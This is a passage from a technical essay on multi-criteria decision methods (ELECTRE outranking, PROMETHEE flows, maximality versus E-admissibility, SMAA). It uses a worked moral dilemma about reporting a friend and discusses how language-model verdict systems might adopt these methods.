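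Both studies also forced the models to choose, so even an outlook that didn't rank two options against each other would have produced a preference between them. Neither study could therefore have found the incomplete orderings that Rabinowicz needs to tell incomparability from parity.

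## How can one option outrank another without a total score?

A weighted sum lets a large enough lead on one value make up for a deficit on another, and so does a set of weighted sums. *Outranking* methods, which compare options two at a time, limit this trade-off. One option outranks another if it does at least as well on enough of the weighted values and doesn't do far worse on any.

Bernard Roy and his colleagues at SEMA, a French consultancy, developed the first of these methods, ELECTRE, in the 1960s. Bouyssou, in *Outranking Methods*, traces it to practical difficulties with scoring functions, which require analysing in detail how much of one attribute is worth how much of another. Roy (1968), in *Classement et choix en présence de points de vue multiples*, gives the example of a company that wants a new product and judges a few dozen candidates on 49 criteria, from export prospects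 to safety. Most of the criteria allow only a grade between "bad" and "very good". The grades can conveniently be coded from −2 to 2, but a weighted sum of the codes assumes that the steps between grades are equal, and Roy warns against assuming this. The company also needed only a reason to drop most of the candidates so that it could study the rest properly, not a full ranking.

### Concordance, veto and kernel

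The simplest version, ELECTRE I, applies two tests to each ordered pair of options. *Concordance* is the total weight of the values on which x scores at least as high as y:

c(x, y) = sum of the weights of all values v with s(x, v) ≥ s(y, v).

For x to outrank y, concordance must reach a threshold, like a qualified majority in a vote. A *veto* blocks this if x is worse than y by more than a set amount on any single value, however high the concordance. If x passes both tests, there is enough reason to treat it as at least as good as y and no strong reason against doing so.

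In the employee's case, suppose the three values have equal weights, the concordance threshold is 0.6, and the veto applies to deficits above 40 points.

| Claim | Concordance | Largest deficit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report outranks Talk | 2/3 | 50, on care | fails (veto) |
| Report outranks Advice | 2/3 | 34, on care | holds |
| Report outranks Silence | 2/3 | 40, on care | holds |
| Advice outranks Talk | 2/3 | 16, on care | holds |
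| Advice outranks Silence | 2/3 | 6, on care | holds |
| Talk outranks Silence | 1 | none | holds |

All six reverse claims fail because their concordance is at most 1/3. Report and Talk are therefore unranked. ELECTRE treats two options as equally good if each outranks the other, but no two options do here.

(Definitions differ at the exact threshold. On the one in Dias and Clímaco (2002), in *Exploring the consequences of imprecise information in choice problems using ELECTRE*, a deficit of exactly 40 passes. On a stricter one, Report and Silence would be unranked too.)

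Report outranks Advice and Advice outranks Talk, yet Report does not outrank Talk. The relation is not transitive, so it is not a partial order. Nor does any option outrank all the others, so a program can't just return the winner. ELECTRE I returns the *kernel* instead, a set of options that meets two conditions:

- no option in the set outranks another option in the set
- every option outside the set is outranked by at least one option inside it

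Here the kernel is Report and Talk. Report belongs to it because nothing outranks Report. Advice and Silence do not, because Report outranks them both. Talk belongs because only Advice outranks it, and Advice is already excluded. A relation without cycles always has exactly one kernel.

If the veto threshold is 50 instead of 40, Report's deficit on care no longer blocks it. Report then outranks every other option and is the only member of the kernel.

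### Weights as votes

The weights in a weighted sum set how much of one value makes up for a loss in another. With equal weights, losing ten points of care lowers the total as much as losing ten points of honesty. If a developer rescored care on a scale of 0 to 10 instead of 0 to 100, its weight relative to the others would have to be ten times larger to keep the same ranking of options.

Bouyssou explains that a weight in ELECTRE is closer to a number of votes. Dividing every care score by 10 leaves concordance unchanged, because concordance depends only on which option scores higher, although the veto threshold would have to shrink from 40 to 4. Weights that a system learned for a sum therefore have no clear meaning in ELECTRE, even if they look the same.

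The exact weights also matter less than they do with a total score. In the employee's case, for every pair except Talk and Silence, honesty and fairness favour one option and care favours the other. With a threshold of 0.6, the rankings are the same for every care weight up to 0.4, whereas the total score favoured Report at 1/3, neither option at 0.375 and Talk at 0.4. Just above 0.4, the combined weight of honesty and fairness falls below 0.6, and every ranking except Talk over Silence disappears.

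Bouyssou suggests setting the weights by asking the user to compare two realistic options that differ on several values, none by a large amount. If the user finds the first at least as good as the second but not the reverse, the combined weight of the values that favour the first must reach the threshold, and the combined weight of the remaining values must not. The answers to several such questions narrow the range of possible weights and thresholds.

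The analyst uses a similar question to set a veto. Suppose one option is better on honesty and fairness but has the worst possible care score, while its rival has the best. If the employee accepts the first option as at least as good, care needs no veto. If she refuses, the analyst raises the low care score until she accepts. If she accepts when the scores are 60 and 100, a gap of 40, the veto threshold for care should be slightly above 40.

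Because weights work like votes, counting the same consideration twice can create a majority. If honesty and fairness partly express one concern, Report's concordance of two thirds over Advice is too high. *Construct your own ELECTRE method*, by Kadziński, Mieszkowski and colleagues, describes a correction for this. When two overlapping values both support the same option, an amount is subtracted from both the supporting weight and the total. Subtracting 0.2 lowers Report's concordance to (2/3 − 0.2)/(1 − 0.2) ≈ 0.58, which is no longer enough to outrank Advice.

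### Thresholds for small differences

In ELECTRE I, a lead of one point counts as much as a lead of fifty. Suppose care has a weight of 0.45. Advice leads Silence by 44 points on both honesty and fairness and trails by six on care, but its concordance is only 0.55, which is too low to rank the pair. Any weighted sum with the same weight for care would put Advice far ahead.

Later versions add two thresholds for each value. A deficit up to the *indifference threshold* q counts as no deficit at all, and a deficit above the *preference threshold* p counts in full. Between them, the value gives partial support. If the deficit is g, the share of the value's weight that counts in favour of x is

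(p − g)/(p − q).

With q = 10, Advice's six-point deficit disappears and its concordance over Silence is 1, whatever the weights.

*ELECTRE Methods* (Figueira, Greco and colleagues, 2010) compares two options on four equally weighted criteria to show why this matters. The first option scores 9.5, 9.5, 8.1 and 5.4, and the second scores 8.3, 8.3, 7.3 and 8.5. The first wins on weighted sums, 8.125 to 8.100, but raising the second's 7.3 to 7.5 makes the second win. With an indifference threshold of 1 and a preference threshold of 2, that change doesn't affect concordance, which is 0.75 for the first option over the second and 0.9 for the second over the first. (The paper prints 0.8 for the latter, but its four terms add up to 0.9.) A veto threshold of 3 stops the first option from outranking the second, because the first trails by 3.1 on the last criterion.

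ELECTRE III, a version that produces a ranking, also replaces the abrupt veto with a gradual one. Discordance d on a value is 0 for deficits up to p, rises in a straight line, and reaches 1 at the veto threshold. The *credibility* of "x outranks y" starts at the concordance. Each value whose discordance is greater than the concordance c then multiplies it by

(1 − d)/(1 − c).

This example uses q = 10, p = 20 and a veto threshold of 60, again with equal weights. For Report over Talk, c is 2/3 and the discordance on care is (50 − 20)/(60 − 20) = 0.75. The credibility is therefore 2/3 × 0.25/(1/3) = 0.5. The table shows the credibility that each row's option outranks each column's.

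| | Report | Talk | Advice | Silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report | – | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Talk | 0.33 | – | 0.87 | 1 |
| Advice | 0.47 | 0.80 | – | 1 |
| Silence | 0 | 0.25 | 0.12 | – |

If a program accepts every claim with a credibility of at least 0.6, Report and Talk stay unranked. Talk and Advice now outrank each other, because most of the gaps between them are small enough to discount under the thresholds.

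### PROMETHEE's flows

Another outranking method, PROMETHEE, which Jean-Pierre Brans introduced in 1982, has no veto. For each pair of options, a *preference function* turns one option's lead over the other on each value into a number between 0 and 1. The method multiplies each number by the value's weight and adds the results. In the simplest form, any lead counts as 1. With equal weights, the degree of preference is then 2/3 for Report over Talk and 1/3 for Talk over Report.

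An option's *positive flow* is the average degree to which it is preferred to the other options. Its *negative flow* is the average degree to which they are preferred to it. The *net flow* is the positive flow minus the negative flow.

PROMETHEE I gives a partial ranking, in which one option is better than another if its positive flow is at least as high, its negative flow is at least as low, and the two options don't tie on both. PROMETHEE II uses net flow alone, so any two options are either ranked or tied.

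The next table shows the flows for two preference functions, one that counts every lead and one that counts only leads of more than 15 points.

| Option | Positive, any lead | Negative, any lead | Net, any lead | Positive, over 15 | Negative, over 15 | Net, over 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Talk | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.11 | 0.44 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
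| Advice | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.11 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Silence | 0.22 | 0.78 | −0.56 | 0.11 | 0.67 | −0.56 |

When every lead counts in full, however small, Report comes first, Talk and Advice tie, and Silence comes last. Report's 50-point deficit on care counts no more than a one-point deficit would. The partial ranking is the same as the complete one here. If no scores are tied, the two degrees for each pair add up to 1, so the two flows of each option also add up to 1. A higher positive flow then always comes with a lower negative flow. A developer who chooses PROMETHEE I to leave hard cases open will therefore find that it rarely does so with the simplest preference function.

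If we ignore leads of 15 points or less, Report now has the higher positive flow but Talk has the lower negative flow, so PROMETHEE I leaves them unranked. Report has a larger share of clear wins than Talk, but also a larger share of clear losses. PROMETHEE II still ranks Report first because it subtracts the negative flow from the positive flow, which discards the information that kept PROMETHEE I from ranking them.

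### What a veto adds

Raising Report's honesty and fairness to 100 would put its total more than 13 points ahead of Talk's at equal weights, but ELECTRE's veto would remain, because only a smaller gap on care can lift it. The veto suits a user who thinks that no amount of honesty can make up for treating someone very badly. A weighted sum can represent that view only by giving care so much weight that care also decides cases where little of it is at stake.

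ELECTRE also gives a reason for each unranked pair. With equal weights, the program can show that honesty and fairness favour reporting the friend, but that reporting does too badly on care, which triggers a veto. If care's weight were 0.5, Report and Advice would instead be unranked because neither side had a large enough majority. A user might respond to the veto by looking for a kinder way to report, and to the lack of a majority by reconsidering the weights.

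Weights can also be given as ranges. Dias and Clímaco look for claims that hold for every acceptable combination of parameters, including claims that one option does *not* outrank another. If care's weight lies between 0.3 and 0.5, Report and Talk are unranked at every weight in that range, because care's veto prevents one from outranking the other and the combined weight of honesty and fairness prevents the reverse. Report and Advice are unranked only when care's weight is above 0.4. The program can therefore distinguish pairs that are unranked across the whole range from pairs whose ranking depends on the weight.

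The method can also distinguish three situations that Pareto dominance does not. A plainly better option can outrank its rival despite a trivial loss, two equally good options can outrank each other, and two options that are hard to compare can be left with neither outranking the other.

The small-improvement test, however, exposes a weakness in ELECTRE I, which can treat an option as equally good as one that dominates it. Report with help (90/40/80) dominates Report, and a dominating option always outranks the one it dominates. But Report also outranks Report with help, because ties count as support and give it a concordance of 2/3, while its ten-point deficit on care is too small for a veto. Report with help also outranks Talk, but only because its 40-point deficit does not exceed the veto threshold. A threshold of 39 would block that ranking.

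A program can avoid the first error by checking dominance separately and using it to break such ties. Raising the concordance threshold above 2/3 would also work, but then the only ranking left among the original four options would be Talk over Silence.

### How often outranking leaves a pair open

Suppose each score is drawn independently and uniformly from 0 to 100, and the values have equal weights. With a concordance threshold of 0.6, the share of pairs that ELECTRE I ranks depends heavily on the veto.

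| Values | No veto | Veto above 60 points | Veto above 40 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100% | 88% | 73% |
| 8 | 73% | 47% | 25% |
| 20 | 50% | 15% | 2% |

With eight or twenty values, outranking without a veto ranks more pairs of options than weights that can shift by a factor of 5/3, which ranked about 58 percent of pairs with eight values and 37 percent with twenty. Outranking ranks far fewer pairs when every value has a veto, because each extra value is another chance for a deficit large enough to trigger one.

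Designers should therefore reserve the veto for a few serious values. If sparing the employee an awkward afternoon had a veto threshold of 40 points, Silence's 60-point lead on that value would stop Talk from outranking Silence, however little weight the value had. ELECTRE allows a separate veto threshold for each value, and a high enough threshold removes the veto.

Having very few criteria causes a different problem. Figueira and colleagues say that ELECTRE's way of combining criteria works best with more than five, up to twelve or thirteen. With three equally weighted values, concordance can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, so every threshold above 1/3 and up to 2/3 sets the same requirement, that one option be at least as good as the other on two or more of the values.

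### Arbitrary thresholds

The most obvious objection to the veto threshold is that nobody can say why a deficit of 40 points should pass and one of 41 should not. With equal weights and a concordance threshold of 0.6, the veto threshold alone determines the kernel.

| Veto threshold | Kernel |
|---|---|
| 50 or more | Report |
| 34 to just under 50 | Report, Talk |
| 16 to just under 34 | Report, Advice |
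| Under 16 | Report, Talk, Advice |

Lowering the threshold from 34 to 33 replaces Talk with Advice. That seems no better than the reversal that a small change in care's weight caused in the totals. ELECTRE III's gradual veto makes the switch from Talk to Advice less abrupt but needs more thresholds. A designer who dislikes a result can also switch methods, since Kadziński and colleagues offer software modules that users can combine into several hundred variants of ELECTRE.

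Roy's school replies that these parameters have no true values to discover. According to Figueira and colleagues, the analyst and the decision-maker construct the weights and vetoes together, and the results are meant to help the decision-maker think. Bouyssou adds that a thorough check of other plausible values should come before any recommendation. In the employee's case, that check shows that Report is in the kernel at every veto threshold and only the other members change.

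This is a good answer for a consultant who spends weeks with a client. It is weaker for a system that gives a verdict within seconds, because the user had no part in setting the parameters and sees only the developer's choices. Such a system would at least have to show which results stay the same when a threshold changes.

### Cycles

Three options that score 60/64/68, 64/68/60 and 68/60/64 form a cycle under ELECTRE I, as in Condorcet's voting paradox but with values in place of voters. The second option outranks the first, the third outranks the second, and the first outranks the third, each because it scores higher on two of the three values.

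Figueira and colleagues argue that intransitivity is a weakness only if we insist in advance that preferences must be transitive. Differences too small to notice can add up to a noticeable one, so indifference is naturally intransitive, and there is no reason to expect majority preferences to be transitive either. Here, with an indifference threshold of five points, the four-point gaps no longer count, so each of the three options outranks the other two. The cycle becomes a three-way tie, which describes them sensibly.

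Roy thought cycles would be rare and proposed merging the options in a cycle into one. Another option outranks the merged option if it outranks at least one option in the cycle. This can remove an option unfairly. In the ELECTRE III example, Talk and Advice outrank each other, so a program would merge them. Report outranks Advice, so it outranks the merged option and becomes the only member of the kernel. Talk drops out even though Report doesn't outrank it.

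### Rank reversal

*Rank reversal* means that the order of two options changes when someone adds or removes a different option. Suppose the company closes its reporting channel, which removes Report. Advice outranks both Talk and Silence, so the kernel of the remaining three options is Advice alone. When Report was on the list, the method kept Talk and dropped Advice instead.

PROMETHEE has the same problem, and even options that nobody would choose can cause it. If every lead counts, Talk and Advice tie only because Talk beats Silence on all three values and Advice beats it on two. Without Silence, Advice ranks above Talk. If we instead keep Silence and add another passive option, such as saying nothing and avoiding the friend, with scores of 15/68/15, Talk ranks above Advice and ties with Report for first place. A third passive option would put Talk alone in first place. A language model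 that generates its own list of options could therefore change the result by listing several ways of doing nothing.

Figueira and colleagues accept that reversals occur in most ELECTRE methods, but argue that methods based on pairwise comparison naturally depend on which options are listed. They say a reversal shows that the comparison between the two options was not robust. They also argue that stability proves little, because a weighted sum can give stable results from numbers with no clear meaning.

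The point about stability is fair, but the rest of the reply doesn't fit the employee's case. Advice outranks Talk whether or not Report is available, because its deficit is 16 points and the veto applies at 40. The reversal comes from the rule for forming the kernel. Dias and Clímaco found a more extreme example with four options and five criteria. At each of five sample weightings, one option outranked another without being outranked in return, yet the kernel included the outranked option and left out the one that outranked it. They recommend basing conclusions on the outranking relation itself, which is also easier to explain. In ELECTRE I, whether one option outranks another does not depend on which other options are on the list.

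Some versions avoid both cycles and reversals by comparing each option with fixed reference profiles, instead of with the other options, and sorting it into one of several ordered categories. Figueira and colleagues give an example with four categories: not advisable, needs significant changes, needs slight changes, and advisable without reservation. A verdict system could use such categories when the user wants to know whether an option is acceptable but doesn't need to know which is best. The designer would then have to justify the reference profiles.

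### Language models and multi-criteria methods

Most research combining language models with multi-criteria decision analysis uses the Analytic Hierarchy Process, which in its standard form gives each criterion one exact weight. *CritLens* (2026) describes several systems in which a model replaces the human experts, or builds the criteria and comparisons from documents. It adds that researchers in this area tend to assume the generated decision model is good enough to use directly.

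Han, Benamara and Zaraté mention ELECTRE and PROMETHEE in *Integrating the Analytic Hierarchy Process with Large Language Models* (2026), but they choose the Analytic Hierarchy Process, and their system ends in a weighted sum. They tested it on 60 legal questions with four small models that are now old. GPT-4o-mini answered 73.3 percent correctly without the method, 78.3 percent with instructions to follow it, and 81.7 percent when the system created a team of specialised agents. The best result is only about five more correct answers than without the method. Instructions to follow the method reduced Llama 3's accuracy from 68.3 to 53.3 percent.

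In the study, groups of law students produced 20 sets of criteria and weights, but the team discarded 12 because the criteria were invalid or the judgments inconsistent. Even people with relevant training evidently find it difficult to give exact ratios of importance.

Wang, Zhang and Mu (2025), in *One for All*, also used the Analytic Hierarchy Process, combined with fuzzy ratings, and asked models to grade suppliers, customer satisfaction and air quality. Accuracy was around 60 percent with plain prompts, around 70 percent with examples or step-by-step reasoning, and around 95 percent after fine-tuning. For the suppliers, the method itself produced the weights behind the reference grades, so a high score there shows that a model can learn to reproduce a weighting without showing that the weighting is right.

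Other designs also end in a single number. In *On Large Language Models as Data Sources for Policy Deliberation* (2025), GPT-4 scored climate policies, and a method called TOPSIS ranked them by how close they were to an ideal option and how far from the worst. For the eleven policies that human assessors had also scored, TOPSIS gave the same top four in the same order with either set of scores. *On the possibilities and limitations of LLM-based multi-agent systems for multi-criteria decision-making* (2026) describes a procedure by Vahidnia in which several copies of a model propose weights, outliers are removed, and the rest are moved towards the average until agreement stabilises. This erases the disagreement that a set of admissible weightings would keep, just as the fuzzy-weight judge of He and colleagues averages away its ranges.

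None of these systems builds an outranking relation. The closest design is in *(Towards) Scalable Reliable Automated Evaluation with Large Language Models* (2026), where a panel of models compares two items. An item wins only if a set share of the panel, such as 75 percent, prefers it. Otherwise the result is a draw. This share works like a concordance threshold, but it counts models instead of values, and a strong objection cannot block a win. A draw can also mean either that the items are equally good or that they cannot be ranked against each other, which ELECTRE treats as separate cases.

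The inputs for a real test already exist. Concordance needs only a number of votes for each principle and judgments like those Buyl and colleagues collected from GPT-4o on 21 principles. A veto would also require the model to label large differences, and somebody would have to check whether it does so reliably.

Current tests of model judges could penalize such a system. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) assumes that a rational judge's preferences form a complete, transitive ranking with ties allowed, and counts how many comparisons would have to change to produce one. If we record Report and Talk as a tie, ELECTRE's result for the employee contains one error by this measure. Any of three single changes would remove the error. One is to rank Report above Talk, which overrides the veto on care.

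## Which options should the verdict return when several remain?

When care's weight c lies between 0.3 and 0.5, Report, Talk and Advice all beat Silence at every admissible weighting, but none of the three ranks above another. The partial ranking therefore does not determine which of them the employee should choose. The system could return all three, narrow them down further or pick one, but each of these needs a rule beyond the ranking itself.

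A *set-valued verdict* returns every option that the system has not ruled out, which is weaker than recommending them all. *Decision-making with E-admissibility given a finite assessment of choices* (Decadt, Erreygers and colleagues, 2022) explains that returning several options means only that the model rejects the others and has too little information to choose among those it returns. A verdict of "Report, Talk or Advice" therefore does not mean that any of the three is fine.

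### Three ways to rule options out

The main rules come from the theory of *imprecise probabilities*, which studies decisions when probabilities are known only within limits. *Decision Making Under Uncertainty Using Imprecise Probabilities* (Troffaes, 2018) compares them using six bets on a coin whose chance of heads is between 28 and 70 percent. Each bet has one payoff for heads and one for tails, and its expected payoff is their average, weighted by probability.

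A weighted total has the same form as an expected payoff, with values in place of outcomes, value scores in place of payoffs and weights in place of probabilities. Weights, like probabilities, are never negative and add up to 1, so the same mathematics applies. The interpretation differs because no later event shows that honesty was the value that mattered, the way a coin's landing shows which bet was best.

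Write T(x, w) for the total of option x at weighting w. After removing the Pareto-dominated options, the rules work as follows:

- *Interval dominance* rules out y if the lowest total of some option x is higher than the highest total of y.
- *Maximality* rules out y if some option x has T(x, w) > T(y, w) at every admissible w.
- *E-admissibility* rules out y if, at every admissible w, some option x has T(x, w) > T(y, w).

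Maximality rules out an option y only if a single other option beats it at every weighting. E-admissibility also rules out y if some option beats it at every weighting but not always the same one, so y survives only if it is best, or tied for best, under at least one weighting.

| Option | Total | c = 0.3 | c = 0.375 | c = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report | 85 − 55c | 68.5 | 64.4 | 57.5 |
| Talk | 55 + 25c | 62.5 | 64.4 | 67.5 |
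| Advice | 64 | 64 | 64 | 64 |
| Silence | 20 + 50c | 35 | 38.8 | 45 |

Interval dominance and maximality both keep Report, Talk and Advice. E-admissibility keeps only Report and Talk, because Advice is not best at any value of c. Report is best below c = 0.375 and Talk is best above it. Even at c = 0.375, where they tie, both score three eighths of a point more than Advice.

Troffaes's example contains a bet just like Advice. It pays 2.35 whether the coin lands heads or tails. No other bet has a higher expected payoff at every admissible probability, so it is maximal. But at each of these probabilities some other bet has an expected payoff of at least 2.4, so it is not E-admissible.

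Interval dominance and maximality can also differ, because interval dominance compares the options' ranges of totals, not their totals at the same weights. Suppose Report with help scores 90/40/79, one point below Report on fairness, so it doesn't dominate Report. It still leads Report by at least 2.65 points at every weight in the range, so maximality drops Report. Interval dominance keeps it, because Report's highest total, 68.5, is above the lowest total of every option.

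Troffaes proves that every E-admissible option is maximal and that every maximal option survives interval dominance. Narrowing the range of weights can only remove options from each set.

### How a compromise drops out

Advice is nearly E-admissible. If it scored 65 on each value instead of 64, it would beat Report at weights above 0.364 and Talk at weights below 0.4. It would be the best option between those weights, so E-admissibility would keep all three options.

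But suppose the range stands for two colleagues, who give care weights of 0.3 and 0.5, and the system admits only those two weightings. Report is best for one colleague and Talk for the other. E-admissibility again excludes Advice, even with its score of 65, although it is second best for both colleagues and trails the best option by only 3.5 points for one and 2.5 for the other. If they have to agree on one option, Advice is the obvious candidate. Maximality keeps it because neither Report nor Talk beats it for both colleagues.

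Maximality compares options two at a time, and the extreme weightings, 0.3 and 0.5, decide each comparison, so it returns the same set whether or not the weightings between them are admissible. The set that E-admissibility returns depends on those intermediate weightings, so a designer who uses it has to decide whether compromises between two outlooks are themselves reasonable outlooks.

Isaac Levi's original definition of E-admissibility assumed that the range of possible weights has no gaps. Decadt and colleagues drop this assumption and show how an ordinary judgment can create a gap. Suppose Advice scores 65 and the employee says, "I don't know whether to report or talk, but one of them must be better than just asking for advice." This rules out the weights from 0.364 to 0.4, where Advice is best or ties for best, and leaves a separate range on each side. Statements that compare two options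 at a time could not do this, because each one only cuts off one end of the range.

The exclusion of Advice in the original example also depends on giving honesty and fairness equal weights. If each may have any weight between 0.2 and 0.4, the admissible weightings include honesty 0.22, care 0.38 and fairness 0.40. With these weights, Report totals 63.2, Talk 63.6 and Advice 64, so Advice is E-admissible. A developer who sets two weights equal to simplify the arithmetic may therefore remove an option without noticing. Maximality returns Report, Talk and Advice whether or not the two weights must be equal.

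### Arguments for maximality and for E-admissibility

An obvious argument for E-admissibility is that, whatever weight in the range the employee settles on, she will find Report or Talk better than Advice. A system that keeps Advice on the list therefore offers her an option she has no reason to take.

Troffaes adds an argument about random choices. In the coin example, choosing one bet with probability 20 percent and another with probability 80 percent gives an expected payoff of 2.4 whichever way the coin lands. This is more than the constant bet's 2.35, so calling that bet optimal seems odd. The employee could likewise report with probability 31.25 percent and talk with probability 68.75 percent, which would give an expected total of 64.375 at every weight for care, compared with 64 for Advice. When the admissible weightings include all compromises, an option is E-admissible if and only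 if no random mix of the others beats it at every weighting.

This argument is weaker for values than for money. The random mix has an average care score of 64.375, but the friend will get either a report, which scores 30, or a talk, which scores 80. Someone who likes Advice because it does tolerably well on every value won't get that from a lottery. In the case of the two colleagues, where Advice scores 65, no lottery between Report and Talk beats Advice for both of them, so the argument is no reason to exclude it.

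The case for maximality is that its results are easy to explain. The system can justify dropping an option by naming one other option that is better at every admissible weighting. To justify dropping Advice under E-admissibility, it has to show that Report is better at some weightings and Talk is better at the rest. Maximality also matches Sen's standard for a rational choice, that no other option is better than the chosen one.

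*Archimedean Choice Functions* (De Bock, 2020) shows that the two rules rest on different principles. Maximality is *binary*, which means that an option survives in a list exactly if it survives against each of the others separately. E-admissibility is not binary, because Advice survives against Report alone and against Talk alone, but not against both together. It is *mixing*, which means that if adding mixtures of the other options to the list would rule an option out, that option is also ruled out without them. Given some technical conditions that both rules meet, the binary property characterises maximality and the mixing property characterises E-admissibility. A rule that has both properties for every possible list of options must maximise expected value under a single probability distribution. For weights, this means maximising the total under a single weighting, so a designer who admits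 several weightings has to give up one of the two properties.

Adding an option can remove others from the maximal or E-admissible set, but it cannot restore one that was already out. The ELECTRE kernel lacks this property, since adding Report brought Talk back into the answer. With either rule, though, removing an option can restore others. If the company closes its reporting channel, Advice becomes E-admissible, because it beats Talk when care's weight is below 0.36. The system then has to run the rule again instead of deleting Report from the old answer.

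The amount of computation hardly matters for lists this short. With four options, interval dominance takes 8 linear programs, maximality takes 12, and E-admissibility takes 4 slightly larger ones. For n options, the counts are 2n, n² − n and n.

### Rules that force one answer

Some users want a single recommendation, and a program can always produce one. The table applies five common rules to the same scores and range of weights. *Regret* is the gap between an option's score and the best option's score at a given weighting.

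| Rule | Report | Talk | Advice | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest worst-case total | 57.5 | 62.5 | 64 | Advice |
| Highest best-case total | 68.5 | 67.5 | 64 | Report |
| Smallest maximum regret | 10 | 6 | 4.5 | Advice |
| Highest total at the midpoint, c = 0.4 | 63 | 65 | 64 | Talk |
| Best at the largest share of weights | 37.5% | 62.5% | 0% | Talk |

Each of the three options wins under at least one rule. Denœux (2019), in *Decision-Making with Belief Functions*, finds the same with a table of investment payoffs, where each of the four undominated investments comes first under at least one of five standard rules. Denœux calls such disagreement disturbing and looks for principles that would settle it.

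The worst-case rule judges each option by the weighting that makes it look worst. This may suit someone who wants to avoid a serious failure by any reasonable standard, but such caution is a value judgment that does not follow from the range of 0.3 to 0.5. Narrowing the range can also make the rule switch to a different option, whereas the set-valued rules only remove options. If the employee decides that care deserves at least 0.4, the worst-case choice changes from Advice to Talk, while maximality just drops Report and Advice from its list.

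The worst-case rule also depends on where each scale starts. Suppose the system measured care from the lowest score on the list, so that every option's care score fell by 30. Every total would fall by 30c, so no option's lead over another would change at any weight. But the lowest totals would be 42.5 for Report, 52.5 for Talk and 49 for Advice, so Talk would win. Decision theorists avoid this problem in the coin example by assuming that one scale of utility applies to all outcomes. That assumption may not hold when a language model scores honesty and care separately. Interval dominance has the same weakness because it also compares totals at different weights.

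The regret rule avoids this by using only differences at the same weighting. However, adding an option that nobody chooses can change its result. In Denœux's example, adding an investment that pays 100 in one scenario and nothing in the other two changes the regret choice from one of the old investments to another. The same can happen to the employee if we add a new option, quietly repaying the money for the friend, that scores 34/100/50. Its total of 71 at c = 0.5 raises Advice's maximum regret to 7 but leaves Talk's at 6. Talk now wins, and the new option is not chosen because its own maximum regret is 9.1. A user would be puzzled to hear that she should talk to her friend instead of seeking advice because repaying the money is also possible.

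Denœux also reports a theorem by Kenneth Arrow and Leonid Hurwicz for choices under complete ignorance. One of its four axioms is that dropping unchosen options must not affect the choice. Under some regularity conditions, the four axioms imply that the choice can depend only on each option's best and worst outcomes. This supports the Hurwicz rule, which mixes the worst and best totals according to a *pessimism index* between 0 and 1. If we treat the admissible weightings as the unknown scenarios, the rule selects Report for an index below 1/6, Talk between 1/6 and 0.7, and Advice above 0.7. The axioms do not fix the index, so the answer to the moral question would depend on how pessimistic the employee is.

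For the employee, choosing the midpoint means using c = 0.4. The system then gives the same answer as if its designer had chosen 0.4 from the start and never mentioned a range, even though a midpoint looks more neutral. *Deck of Cards method for Hierarchical, Robust and Stochastic Ordinal Regression* (2024) describes a similar choice in robust ordinal regression, which keeps every value function that fits a user's judgments. Because this often leaves too many rankings open, the options are ranked by an approximate centre of the compatible functions.

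The midpoint also depends on whether we write the range as weights or as ratios of care's weight to the total weight of the other values. If care's weight runs from 0.3 to 0.44, the midpoint is 0.37 and Report wins. If we take the midpoint of the ratios instead, it corresponds to a weight of 0.378, and Talk wins.

### Counting the weightings that favour each option

*Stochastic multicriteria acceptability analysis* (SMAA) finds the weights that would make each option the preferred one and reports how much of the range of possible weights they cover, instead of picking one point in that range. Lahdelma, Hokkanen and Salminen (1998) introduced it in *SMAA* for groups of decision-makers who need not state any preferences.

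A program draws many weightings at random, ranks the options at each and counts the results. The original method considered only first place, and Lahdelma and Salminen's *SMAA-2* (2001) extended it to all ranks. The *rank acceptability index* is the share of weightings at which an option takes a given place. With care's weight spread evenly between 0.3 and 0.5, the shares in percent are:

| Option | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
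|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report | 37.5 | 3.4 | 59.1 | 0 |
| Talk | 62.5 | 7.5 | 30.0 | 0 |
| Advice | 0 | 89.1 | 10.9 | 0 |
| Silence | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

This table is more informative than naming a single winner. Talk comes first most often, Report usually comes first or third, and Advice is nearly always second. Someone looking for an option that most people could accept would learn more from the second column than from the first.

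SMAA-2 also calculates a *central weight vector* for each option, which is the average of the weightings that put it first. In this example, care's central weight is 0.3375 for Report and 0.4375 for Talk. *A fairness-aware extension of Stochastic Multicriteria Acceptability Analysis for ranking* (2026) describes this as finding the weights that would justify ranking each option first. A verdict system could tell the employee that talking suits someone who gives care a little under half of the weight, and reporting suits someone who gives it about a third. If the scores are also uncertain, a *confidence factor* gives the probability that an option comes first at its own central weights.

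These shares, like those for comparisons of two options, depend on the probability distribution over the weights. When nothing is known about the weights, the distribution is usually assumed to be uniform, as in *Mitigating subjectivity and bias in AI development indices* (2024), a paper on country rankings. If all weightings of honesty, care and fairness are equally likely, Report comes first in 59 percent of cases, Talk in 37 percent and Advice in 4 percent.

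Suppose the system now splits care into kindness and loyalty and gives each option the same score for kindness as for loyalty. No moral fact has changed, but a uniform distribution over the four weights gives care, on average, twice the share of honesty or fairness. Talk now comes first in 65 percent of cases and Report in 30 percent. Denœux makes the same objection to weighting scenarios equally. In the investment example, splitting one economic scenario into a version with life on Mars and a version without it changes which investment comes first. A verdict system that lets a language model write its own list of values has this problem whenever the model lists one concern under two names.

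In *Inducing a probability distribution in Stochastic Multicriteria Acceptability Analysis* (2023), Arcidiacono, Corrente and Greco try to derive the distribution from the user's judgments. Definite preferences rule out weightings, as before. Tentative ones, such as "I have a certain tendency to prefer Report to Talk", change the probabilities of the rest. The program finds a reference weighting that reflects the user's comparisons, then gives sampled weightings lower probabilities the farther they are from it. Finally, it adjusts the probabilities to make the stated comparisons as likely as possible. An earlier method used the same tentative judgments but could give almost identical weightings very different probabilities.

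Fitting the distribution to the user's statements is better than assuming a uniform one that nobody believes in, but it can't settle a choice the user finds hard. If the employee says that she leans towards Report, a distribution that fits her statement must put more than half its probability on weights below 0.375. The analysis then returns Report as the more likely winner, which only repeats what she said. The method is more useful for pairs she did not compare, where it shows what her leanings imply.

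Talk's share of 62.5 percent is also easy to misread as the probability that talking is right. It would be that probability only if the weightings were rival estimates of one correct weighting and the distribution described our evidence about it. If the weightings are reasonable priorities instead, a small share for Report is no evidence against reporting.

### Returning at most a few options

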